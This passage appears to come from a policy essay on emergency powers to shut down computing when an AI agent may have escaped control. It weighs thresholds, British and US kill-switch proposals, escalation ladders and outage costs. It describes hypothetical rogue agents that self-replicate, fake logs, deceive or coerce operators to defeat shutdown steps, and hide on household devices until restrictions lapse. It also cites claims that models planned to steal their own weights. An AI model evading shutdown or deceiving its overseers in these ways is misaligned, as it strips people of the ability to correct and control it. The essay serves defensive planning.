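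Officials also have to decide what counts as disproof. One all-clear from a test that the agent cannot influence is enough when $10 trillion is at stake, but when $550 trillion is at stake, it takes three in a row, each from an independent test. If officials treat every all-clear as another trick, the suspension will never end. They can avoid this by deciding before an emergency what evidence would settle the matter, and by choosing evidence from equipment the agent cannot reach.

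The case for suspending first assumes that a suspension is easy to undo. If it isn't, the official would no longer have a special reason to suspend first and investigate afterwards, even if the losses were still unequal, and would again have to compare the probabilities and losses on each side.

Shutting down computing seems to be much quicker than restarting it, even for a company working on its own machines. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut off its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, but had to check each workload individually before letting it resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar, earlier pause. The company withdrew internal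 access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in unexpected ways. After building new tests and monitoring, it restored only limited access. Researchers could tolerate these delays, but a hospital could not wait weeks for someone to clear its booking system.

Whether a suspension is worth ordering can therefore depend on how long it lasts. Suppose it costs $2 billion an hour, would completely prevent the harm from a real threat, and would continue until somebody disproved the alarm. With a 0.9% chance of a real threat and $10 trillion at stake, suspending prevents about $89 billion of harm on average, so it is worth ordering only if the official expects it to last less than about 45 hours. An official who has no idea how anyone could disprove the alarm cannot estimate how long the suspension will last, and has no good reason to call it reversible.

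The available measures also become harder to reverse as a system spreads. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is relatively straightforward. They are unsure whether shutdown is possible once a system has spread to personal computers, and their ideas for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid, pervasive cyberweapons, and electromagnetic pulses that would disable electronics over a wide area. This supports acting early, while switching off the power may still be enough, but last-resort measures such as a pulse could not be quickly undone, so reversibility cannot justify them.

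### The campaign for a public power to stop

OpenAI's rule binds only OpenAI, which can change it at any time. Campaigners and legislators want governments to have their own power to intervene. Most are asking only for the ability to stop AI systems in an emergency, without a presumption in favour of using that power.

In Britain, ControlAI describes Sobel's amendment as a last-resort power for emergencies and says more than ten MPs from several parties support it. Sobel has called the gap between the threat and the country's preparedness "untenable", and titled an article on the subject "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch". Sobel has also proposed banning superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No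 10 says no*).

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave the campaign more official backing in November. It identified ten critical gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One, which the committee wants the government to close, is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a system is safe. It wants a government that answers to Parliament to make the final decision about acceptable risks.

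A power to halt deployment would apply to models rather than buildings. But the committee also notes that American and Chinese firms, which are outside the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. A British minister may be unable to make such a firm switch off its model, and could be left with only the option of shutting down a data centre in Britain. That strengthens Sobel's case for a power over buildings, even though using it would harm more people.

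The committee also lists the absence of safety evidence before release as a gap. Requiring such evidence would put the burden of proof on developers before anyone else depends on the system, so a mistaken refusal would do much less harm than a mistaken suspension. ControlAI favours something similar in the United States, where it wants a licensing system to ensure that developers' models pose no risk to the public before, during and after development.

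Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, want American developers to keep a working way to slow or stop their most powerful systems, and want the government to be able to order its use. Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport, and that systems may resist human intervention. Moran expects AI to keep advancing and thinks it should, but wants people to "keep the capability to control the technology we build". Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weak evidence that voters would accept suspending unless the alarm is disproved, because people can support an off switch and still want strong proof before anyone uses it.

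### Would a low bar lead to constant or abusive shutdowns?

The main objection is that a government with this power would use it too often. In the earlier example, an official who acted on every warning would order about 112 suspensions for each real threat. A minister could also abuse the rule by shutting down a platform that critics relied on and then pointing out that nobody had ruled out a rogue agent there. Criminals or a hostile state could fake the signs of an escaped system to make the government cut off its own hospitals.

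In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a new British government clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspection does far less harm than a shutdown, but a minister with similar discretion to shut down data centres would face few limits.

Supporters reply that the power need not be all or nothing. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the government's response would range from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, depending on the incident's severity. Companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, thinks developers would benefit too: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that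 controlling dangerous AI after its release would take "much more invasive measures", if it was possible at all.

These replies are better at limiting the damage from each false alarm than at preventing false alarms. Slowing down one company's model is easy to defend on weak evidence because it does little harm to other people, but the same defence doesn't apply to a mass suspension. Records would help investigators discover that a minister had lied, but would be less useful against one who was merely careless. If the law requires only that nobody has disproved the alarm, a court will struggle to find that a careless minister broke it.

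A time limit would deal with more of the objection. The law could presume in favour of suspending for a fixed number of hours, after which the government would need positive evidence to continue. The official in Dublin could then act before midnight without proving anything, and the hospital would know when its system was due back. But the limit would have to be long enough for investigators to search the machines, or the agent might still be on them when the power returned.

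## The case for demanding strong proof first

Some people would demand positive evidence before the shutdown, rather than a few hours into it. They would have the official in Dublin leave the machines on at midnight unless somebody has shown that an AI system is out of control and that closing these buildings would stop it. A strict version would have a court check the evidence first, as Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress would require before the government could block a model.

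### Most alarms would be false

The earlier example had 112 suspensions for each real threat, and that number falls quickly as the official demands more evidence. Suppose the official waits for one or two further tests to confirm the warning, each as accurate as the second test in that example and independent of the others. The same million suspicious situations, 100 of them real threats, would then turn out like this.

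| Evidence required | Suspensions | False alarms among them | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First warning only** | 10,089 | 9,999 | 10 |
| **One confirming test** | 581 | 500 | 19 |
| **Two confirming tests** | 98 | 25 | 27 |

If the official requires two confirming tests before a shutdown, about three in four shutdowns are justified. Compared with acting on every warning, this policy misses 17 more real threats but avoids almost 10,000 shutdowns. At $20 billion each, those shutdowns would cost about $200 trillion, so the policy is better than acting on every warning unless a missed threat costs more than about $12 trillion. The second test is harder to defend. Compared with requiring only one test, requiring both avoids 483 shutdowns but misses eight more threats, which is worthwhile only if a missed threat costs less than about $1.2 trillion.

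Setting the standard of proof in advance also keeps the official from choosing a threshold on the day. Otherwise, an official who is frightened or has other motives could justify almost any shutdown by imagining a worse disaster.

Whoever writes the standard also has to imagine how large a disaster might be. Requiring two confirming tests may be sensible when the possible loss is $1 trillion and far too strict when it is $10 trillion. The table also depends on the tests finishing before the delay does any harm, which is the weakest point in the case for strong proof.

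### Hospitals and tax offices use the same machines

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of a June Commons debate, gives some idea of how much in Britain depends on shared computing. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Multi-year agreements tie the tax authority and the National Health Service further to these platforms. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, said that about 55% of central government organisations have more than 60% of their systems in the cloud. Alex Sobel, the MP behind the proposed shutdown power, pointed out that most of the country's data centres are in Greater London. A suspension there could close both a service's main site and its backup.

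Onwurah has spent seven years asking ministers how dependent the government is on the two companies, and says nobody in government keeps track. An official who doesn't know which services run in a building can't estimate the harm from closing it. Supporters of strong proof think that official should assume the harm is large. If closing the building does ten times as much harm as the official guessed, the threshold for acting is also ten times higher.

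The wording of the proposed British power illustrates this worry. Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, counts "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services" as a catastrophe that could justify a shutdown. Closing several large London data centres might itself cause such disruption. The clause would also keep a data centre closed until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another, however long that took. The clause itself does not require the minister to weigh the harm from the shutdown against the harm from the threat, although the detailed regulations might.

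However, heavy dependence on the cloud makes both shutting down and waiting more dangerous. An agent loose on the platform that holds a hospital's records may be able to corrupt or delete them, so the hospital could lose its systems even if the official leaves the platform running. Patients would then need a working backup, which better evidence can't replace. In the June debate, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee proposed limiting how many customers in one sector may use the same managed service provider, a firm that runs other organisations' technology. Such a limit would reduce the damage from both a mistaken suspension and a real attack.

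### Governments could misuse the power

Internet shutdowns, in which officials order telecoms companies to cut off or slow down people's access, are the closest precedent. In *Emboldened Offenders, Endangered Communities*, the digital rights group Access Now (2025) counted 296 of them in 54 countries during 2024. In *Internet Shutdowns*, the UN human rights office (2022) found that governments often cite public safety or national security, and that many shutdowns come during protests or elections. Violence rose after many of the shutdowns justified on safety grounds, so they often seem to have failed even at their official purpose.

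Access Now's list includes democracies. India accounted for 84 of the shutdowns in 2024, although its Supreme Court had ruled four years earlier that such orders must be published and proportionate. This supports the fear of abuse, but it is also evidence against relying on a legal standard alone. A demanding test does little if the government decides whether it has met the test and a court reviews that decision months later.

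Sobel's clause has some safeguards. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would also have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If the government used its enforcement powers against an operator, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation, but the clause doesn't give that right to a hospital that lost its booking system in the shutdown. Nobody outside the government would have to approve the shutdown beforehand. The clause also covers people who use AI as a tool, so a minister could invoke it against ordinary hackers.

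Governments might also use shutdowns against each other. Onwurah cited the American directive in June, which cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, as a warning about relying on American suppliers. In a University of Surrey paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski call this danger the "foreign kill switch". They advise Britain to run advanced AI locally and to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments. American officials could also be suspicious of Britain. If a British minister closed an American company's data centre, they would want to know whether the emergency was real, and a strict standard of proof would at least ensure that there was evidence for them to examine.

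The comparison with internet shutdowns has limits, because a government that cuts off mobile internet in a restless province can keep its own ministries online. A mass suspension of shared computing would probably take down some of the government's own services, so it would be a clumsy way to silence critics. Closing one platform that the critics use would be much more tempting. The danger of abuse is therefore greatest for small, targeted shutdowns, where a false alarm would do the least harm and the case for acting on weak evidence is otherwise strongest. In those cases, independent people with access to the secret evidence would protect against abuse better than a higher standard of proof that the minister alone interprets.

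### The shutdown might do its damage and still fail

Even a well-founded and honest order may fail. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined several extreme measures, including a worldwide internet shutdown, and concluded that they could do enormous collateral damage and might not stop the system. These measures target an AI that has already spread around the world, so the findings are less relevant to closing a few buildings in the first hours. But they do suggest that governments have no dependable last resort if an early suspension fails.

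By the earlier formula, C/(eL), a suspension that prevents only part of the loss needs a more probable threat to justify it. If the agent can rebuild from a single surviving copy, the effectiveness, e, can fall quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose a suspension has a 95% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others. It has a 60% chance of stopping all of ten copies, but only a 0.6% chance of stopping all of a hundred. If the suspension costs $20 billion and the loss would be $10 trillion, the action threshold rises from 0.2% for a perfect suspension to 0.33% for ten copies and 34% for a hundred. Above 121 copies, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the official should not suspend even if the threat is certain.

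This problem is worst for a country acting alone, because it can't reach copies abroad. According to *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told reporters covering Britain's proposed switch that a single country's switch would be mostly ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure.

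One reply is that most AI still runs in places that somebody can switch off. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide from a British trade body, argues that closing data centres would be effective because third-party data centres host nearly all current AI, though local devices are harder to control. That is true of AI in general, but an escaped agent has more reason than most software to move. A better reply is that effectiveness depends partly on preparation, so a government that refuses to prepare because it thinks shutdowns don't work makes them less likely to work. Sobel's clause would require operators to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, set up secure communication with the minister and hold regular exercises.

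### What Britain refused and what it offered instead

The British government refused the power mainly on the grounds that it would not work. According to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, the Cabinet Office said on 11 September 2026 that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". It also said that the same systems would remain available abroad. The headline of Hale's report quotes a blunter version, that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

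Both reasons are stronger against a ban on AI than against Sobel's clause. The clause would let a minister close particular data centres, or stop particular systems running in them, which doesn't require turning off all AI. Removing a dangerous copy of a model from a building in London isn't pointless just because the model is available in America. But its availability abroad does matter if copies there can do the same harm to Britain, as copies of a well-connected agent probably can.

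The refusal did not rule out other measures. Three days earlier, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) had reported that ministers opposed Sobel's superintelligence ban but were open to narrower action on national security. Later that month, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the power and data centres to build it and copyright law prevents training it. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law. Copyright holders can sue a developer, but that is not a ban, and neither obstacle would stop a foreign model from running in a British data centre.

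On 12 October, the government set out its alternative in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which would have to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. It did not yet exist, and officials were still developing the plans with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. Narayan also announced an extension of a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software. Its two pilots had found and fixed 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments.

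The government also said it would consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report near misses. These records could improve the shutdown decision by helping officials estimate how often suspicious situations turn out to be real threats, which they currently have almost no data to do. But a response team without the power to shut anything down would depend on operators' cooperation, or on whatever other powers ministers could find. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that an incident involving agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed for, which would leave less time to persuade operators.

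Ministers have since moved towards more oversight but have not adopted the shutdown power. The clause that Smith described, on inspecting and testing foreign companies' AI, came within about two weeks of Narayan's statement. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on four guardrails. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not specify how. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the cyber security bill. The bill would cover data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, whereas the official in Dublin has ten.

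Some peers had also asked for emergency powers. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported a different criticism of the idea, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Relying less on it would give Britain more control over the systems it uses, but would take years and not help during an emergency.

### Proof may arrive after a suspension has stopped working

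If the agent is spreading, a suspension will be less useful after the investigation than before it, contrary to the assumption behind the demand for proof. Suppose the agent in the last calculation has 16 copies at two o'clock, when the first warning arrives, and the number doubles every hour. A suspension still has a 95% chance of stopping each copy.

| Time | Copies | Chance that the threat is real | Action threshold |
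|---|---|---|---|
| **2 p.m., first warning** | 16 | 0.9% | 0.45% |
| **4 p.m., one test confirms it** | 64 | 14% | 5.3% |
| **5 p.m., complete proof** | 128 | 100% | Above 100% |

The official should suspend at two o'clock, even though the warning is probably false. Suspending then has an average net benefit of about $19 billion. Waiting until four, and suspending only if the test confirms the warning, reduces that to less than $2 billion. By five the official is certain that the threat is real, but a suspension is no longer worth its cost.

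The conclusion depends on the doubling time, which is invented. If the agent in Dublin stays where it is until midnight, as it may, the official has most of the day to investigate. Supporters of strong proof can therefore reasonably ask for evidence that the agent is spreading before they give up on waiting. Their case is weaker if that evidence also takes hours to collect, or if it would come from logs the agent controls. An official who waited for proof in those conditions would be choosing to leave the machines running regardless of the truth, and lawmakers who required complete proof would have made that choice in advance.

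## The case for small, reversible steps

So far, the official in Dublin has had to choose between suspending the computing that hospitals and banks depend on and leaving a possible rogue agent running. A third group blames this dilemma on poor preparation. With better plans and equipment, the official could slow the agent down or cut off one building while investigators worked. Milder measures do less harm than a mass suspension, so weaker evidence is enough to justify them. Such a plan, called a graduated response, sets out measures from mild to severe, each with its own trigger. The American AI Kill Switch Act proposes something similar for a single company's models, and Californian utilities already cut power to limited areas before dangerous fire weather.

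### Three measures and their thresholds

The cost-loss rule gives each measure its own threshold. In an invented example, the agent would do $1 trillion of harm if nobody intervened. The official could throttle recently opened accounts, limiting their computing and outgoing traffic. They could instead isolate one building, whose better-prepared tenants would move to their spare sites, or suspend computing widely. A harsher measure makes sense only if the extra harm it prevents is worth the extra cost.

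| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Threshold for moving up to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Throttle suspicious accounts** | $20 million | 10% | 0.02% |
| **Isolate one building** | $500 million | 50% | 0.12% |
| **Suspend widely** | $20 billion | 80% | 6.5% |

The last threshold, for example, comes from an extra cost of $19.5 billion and an extra $300 billion of harm prevented.

In the earlier calculations, the first warning meant a 0.9% chance of a real threat. An official who could only suspend widely would do nothing, because suspending widely is better than doing nothing only when the chance is above 2.5%. An official with all three measures would isolate the building, for an average net benefit of about $4 billion. If a second test confirmed the warning, the chance would rise to 14%, and the official should suspend widely. If the test came back clear, the chance would fall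 to 0.09%, and the official should reconnect the building but keep the throttle on.

Small steps also make false alarms affordable. At 112 warnings for each real threat detected, isolating a building after every warning would cost $56 billion and prevent $500 billion of harm. Suspending computing widely after every warning would cost $2.2 trillion and prevent $800 billion of harm.

The milder measures make a mass suspension harder to justify, since its threshold rises from 2.5% to 6.5% if isolation can prevent half the loss. But if $10 trillion is at stake, every threshold falls to a tenth of its value, and the first warning is enough to justify an immediate wide suspension, which a graduated plan allows without trying milder measures first.

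The example makes a generous assumption about isolation, which could prevent half the loss only if much of the agent's activity depended on one building. In the Dublin case, the agent is also running in Singapore and Brazil. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many rather than two or three, so a real plan may have a large gap between its middle and top measures.

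### Brown University's six rungs

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, the Brown University paper by Colgan and colleagues, sets out a more detailed series of escalating steps for the United States. For each step, it identifies who would act and a reason the step might fail.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Detect and monitor** | Developer, deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
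| **2. Disconnect voluntarily, revoke credentials** | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| **3. Shut down the model** | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| **4. Shut down the facility** | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| **5. Compel network disconnection** | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | Many private firms have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
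| **6. Cut grid power** | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computing abroad |

In the Dublin case, the first rung may have failed because of false logs, there may be more accounts than the eleven known ones, and the developer can't reach the machines. The fourth rung is the first at which the Portuguese hospital group would lose its appointment system. A mass suspension would mean using the fourth, fifth or sixth rung at many sites at once.

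Grid power comes last because cutting it is the most disruptive and least precise measure. Colgan and colleagues think officials would want it mainly in a mid-level emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable machines and its developer can't stop it. Their example is an agent that has broken into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and is extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. If civilisation were at stake, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

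Even then, the paper calls a grid cutoff a weak backstop. If private firms refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that going to court could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

A ladder with six rungs may also be less safe than it looks. If each of the first five had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail about once in 3,000 emergencies. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could make several fail together by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people responsible for them. If one successful deception defeats all five, the chance that they all fail rises to 20%. Extra rungs help most when they depend on different people and evidence.

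### Automatic halts for accidents, authorised ones for adversaries

Somebody also has to decide which measures may start without human approval. Gruetzemacher would base this decision on the cause of the emergency. Control can be lost by accident, for example when many trading or scheduling agents react to each other too fast for people to follow. Breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem, so a circuit breaker suits these cases. This is an automatic halt that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. Nuclear reactors and power grids have similar devices.

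Against an adversarial system, which adapts to whatever people do, Gruetzemacher wants responders to escalate deliberately, get more senior approval for each harsher measure, and relax nothing until investigators have verified that the threat is gone. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for large-scale shutdowns of critical infrastructure because a false alarm would do so much damage.

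The distinction between an accident and an adversary is useful for planning but hard to make during an emergency. If the official mistakes an adversary for an accident, a quick reset lets the agent loose again. The opposite mistake may leave the hospital waiting weeks for a verification it didn't need. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't include a way to tell the two apart. An unsure official could start with an automatic halt of one building and require a person's approval to extend the halt or reconnect the suspect machines.

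### What stock markets have learned from automatic halts

American stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in a day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the broader S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

In March 2020, the 7% rule stopped trading four times in ten days. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the more than 9,000 listed securities all halted in time, and that every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. It concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. However, the index fell further after every halt, and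 the group was partly judging its own system, since its members were the exchanges, their industry's self-regulator and advisers from large trading firms.

Economists disagree about the magnet effect, the idea that an approaching halt speeds up selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who fear being stuck with shares they can't sell. These investors sell early, which pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely. The researchers tested the model on trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, trading increased and falls became more likely (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

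Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found instead that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but a stabilising effect overall. The working group also saw no magnet effect, partly because the index kept falling past 7% after the halts. That continued fall is weak evidence because it doesn't show why people were selling beforehand, and four halts in one crisis are too few to settle the question.

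China's experience is a clearer warning. At the start of 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. According to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, trading first halted on 4 January at 1:12 p.m. and stopped for the day at 1:33, which left about six minutes of trading between the two halts. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator withdrew the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the two levels were too low and too close together. The regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good.

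American exchanges had made much the same mistake in October 1997, when a 4.5% fall triggered a half-hour halt. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the fall had passed 7%, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then set the trigger levels much further apart. Exchanges can also keep using short halts even when they become routine. South Korea stops trading for 20 minutes when an index falls 8%, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that the halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year.

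A computing ladder could have its own magnet effect. If customers see one building shut down and expect the rest to follow, they may all try to move at once and fill the spare capacity that the hospital needs. Wide gaps between the triggers would make that less likely, and better triggers might too. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, advises regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working rather than rely on price alone. For computing, software that keeps opening accounts and copying itself would be a better trigger than unusually heavy use.

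The comparison also makes automatic halts look easier than they would be. Exchanges receive a new index value every second, so nobody argues about whether the index has fallen 7%, but there is no such index for loss of control. And a trader who waits 15 minutes usually loses much less than a patient whose hospital can't open its records.

### What makes a step reversible

Turning the power back on reverses only part of a shutdown. Customers need a way to manage while the systems are down, and operators need to know when and how to restart them.

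**Fallback systems.** PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group, warned Parliament that an operator with no fallback has a reason to keep a compromised AI system running, because switching it off would cause immediate, visible harm. It proposed that essential services identify which functions must continue, keep a basic way of running them, and test it regularly. A hospital might keep printed appointment lists and a copy of urgent records on its own machines. If fallbacks halved the cost of the wide suspension in the example, its threshold would fall from 6.5% to about 3.2%. Gruetzemacher expects officials to act more readily when they know the harm will be manageable.

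**Exemptions.** Exempting services that must stay on would also reduce the harm, but it would give the agent places to hide. Suppose exemptions cut the cost of the wide suspension from $20 billion to $8 billion. If the suspension still prevented 70% of the loss, its threshold would fall to about 3.8%. If it prevented only 60%, the threshold would rise to 7.5%, higher than with no exemptions. Moving exempt services to separate machines in advance would be safer than leaving them running beside the suspect accounts.

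**Drills.** American exchanges rehearse their halts several times a year. While preparing for a test in June 2019, they found that their plans for reopening the day after a full closure differed. They adopted a common procedure in March 2020 and tested it successfully that September. During the March 2020 halts, the Chicago futures exchange CME had to stop trading manually, which took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. An AI agent could do a lot in a minute, so data centres would need to find such problems before an emergency.

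A suspension order could lapse after six hours unless a second official renewed it, so that nobody could leave a hospital cut off by forgetting about the order. During the trading halts of March 2020, exchanges similarly told traders the exact second trading would resume. But a rogue agent that knew the expiry time would also know how long to wait. Gruetzemacher describes one that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles it when the authorities relax their restrictions.

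**Restart rules.** The shutdown should therefore expire separately for each customer. The hospital's system could return on time, on clean machines with new passwords, while the suspect accounts stayed off until investigators had cleared them. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until that check is complete. If the restart conditions were written beforehand, the official would not have to invent them while patients waited.

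### Could the threat outrun the ladder?

Critics object that a dangerous agent won't wait while officials escalate one small step at a time. Colgan and colleagues concede that their analysis leaves out agents that can set themselves up elsewhere before anyone can detect them and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

One reply is to skip steps when the stakes are high enough, as in the $10 trillion example. Another is to automate. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", although the company's automatic shutdown failed in September. Automation is easiest to defend for one company's research or a single building. The hardest case is a fast, hostile agent spread across many shared sites, because there may be no time for approval, but a false automatic shutdown would be a disaster.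 Gruetzemacher allows automatic halts in that case only at extreme thresholds, when people may have lost the ability to respond.

Early steps might also tip the agent off. Suppose throttling has a one-in-five chance of alerting the agent, and an alerted agent would scatter, reducing the effectiveness of a later suspension from 80% to 20%. Throttling first would then make the suspension 12 percentage points less effective on average, while the throttle itself prevents only 10% of the loss. The official would do better to start with something the agent can't see, such as copying the cloud company's network records, and then go straight to isolation. Frequent unannounced drills could also help, because an agent that had seen many buildings disconnect for practice would have trouble recognising a real shutdown.

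A concealed threat is harder to deal with, because no trigger works if nothing suspicious appears. Supporters can reply only that a mass suspension also needs a warning, and that small steps, which disrupt less, let the official act on weaker warnings.

The remaining worry is that officials would take the mild steps and stop there. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, claims that when AI companies observed models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident instead of taking the models offline. Officials would have different motives, but they could easily persuade themselves that isolating one building was enough. In the example, an official who isolated only one building after the second test had confirmed the warning would forgo an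 average benefit of about $22 billion.

A plan could counter this by making escalation the default, so that the next measure starts at a set time unless a named official stops it and records why. This default would have to apply only to the milder measures. If it applied to every measure, computing across several countries could be suspended because an official was asleep or unreachable.

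## What a mistaken suspension would cost

All three views depend on C, the harm a suspension does. The earlier examples used an invented value of $20 billion for C. No government appears to have ordered a mass suspension, so the best evidence comes from failures that cut off computing for many organisations at once. Most of those failures were milder than a deliberate shutdown would be.

### What past failures cost

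On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes to cause $15 billion*. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and told investors it had lost $380 million in revenue. The insurance broker Burns & Wilcox noted that hospitals cancelled non-urgent surgery.

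Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud failures, did not count the knock-on losses of other businesses. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that the direct loss consists of lost revenue plus extra expenses, and that healthcare companies bore $1.94 billion of it. Semafor's *CrowdStrike's outage costs companies billions* reported that Parametrix thought the worldwide loss could reach $15 billion. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the American companies' losses, because large companies bear the first part of a loss themselves and buy policies with low limits. Insurance claims therefore understate the total damage.

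CrowdStrike's update broke computers on desks and at airport gates, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A suspension would leave those computers working but cut them off from the servers they rely on. Parametrix warns insurers against using the CrowdStrike outage as their main guide to cloud failures, partly because American hospitals were less exposed to failures at the big cloud providers.

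The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 is a better guide to restarting. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a software error deleted the internet address of a database service in Virginia that many other Amazon services use. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers then tried to re-establish contact with all of them, but its attempts timed out before it could finish, and it fell further behind with each retry. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and some customers of its data-analysis service waited until the next day.

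The Amazon outage was the largest event Parametrix had ever recorded, according to *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant*. Even so, servers already running when the fault began kept running. A suspension would turn those off too, and their owners would all want to restart them at the same time, so recovery could be slower than it was for Amazon.

The largest outage of 2026 began on 12 November, when Microsoft's email, document and AI services failed around the world after a network upgrade. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in total. Microsoft expects to lose more than $200 million in revenue, according to *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026). *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (CBS News, 2026) reports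 that the consultancy Anderson Economic Group put American losses from all of November's technology failures at more than $6 billion, but that total includes separate failures that disrupted flights and banking.

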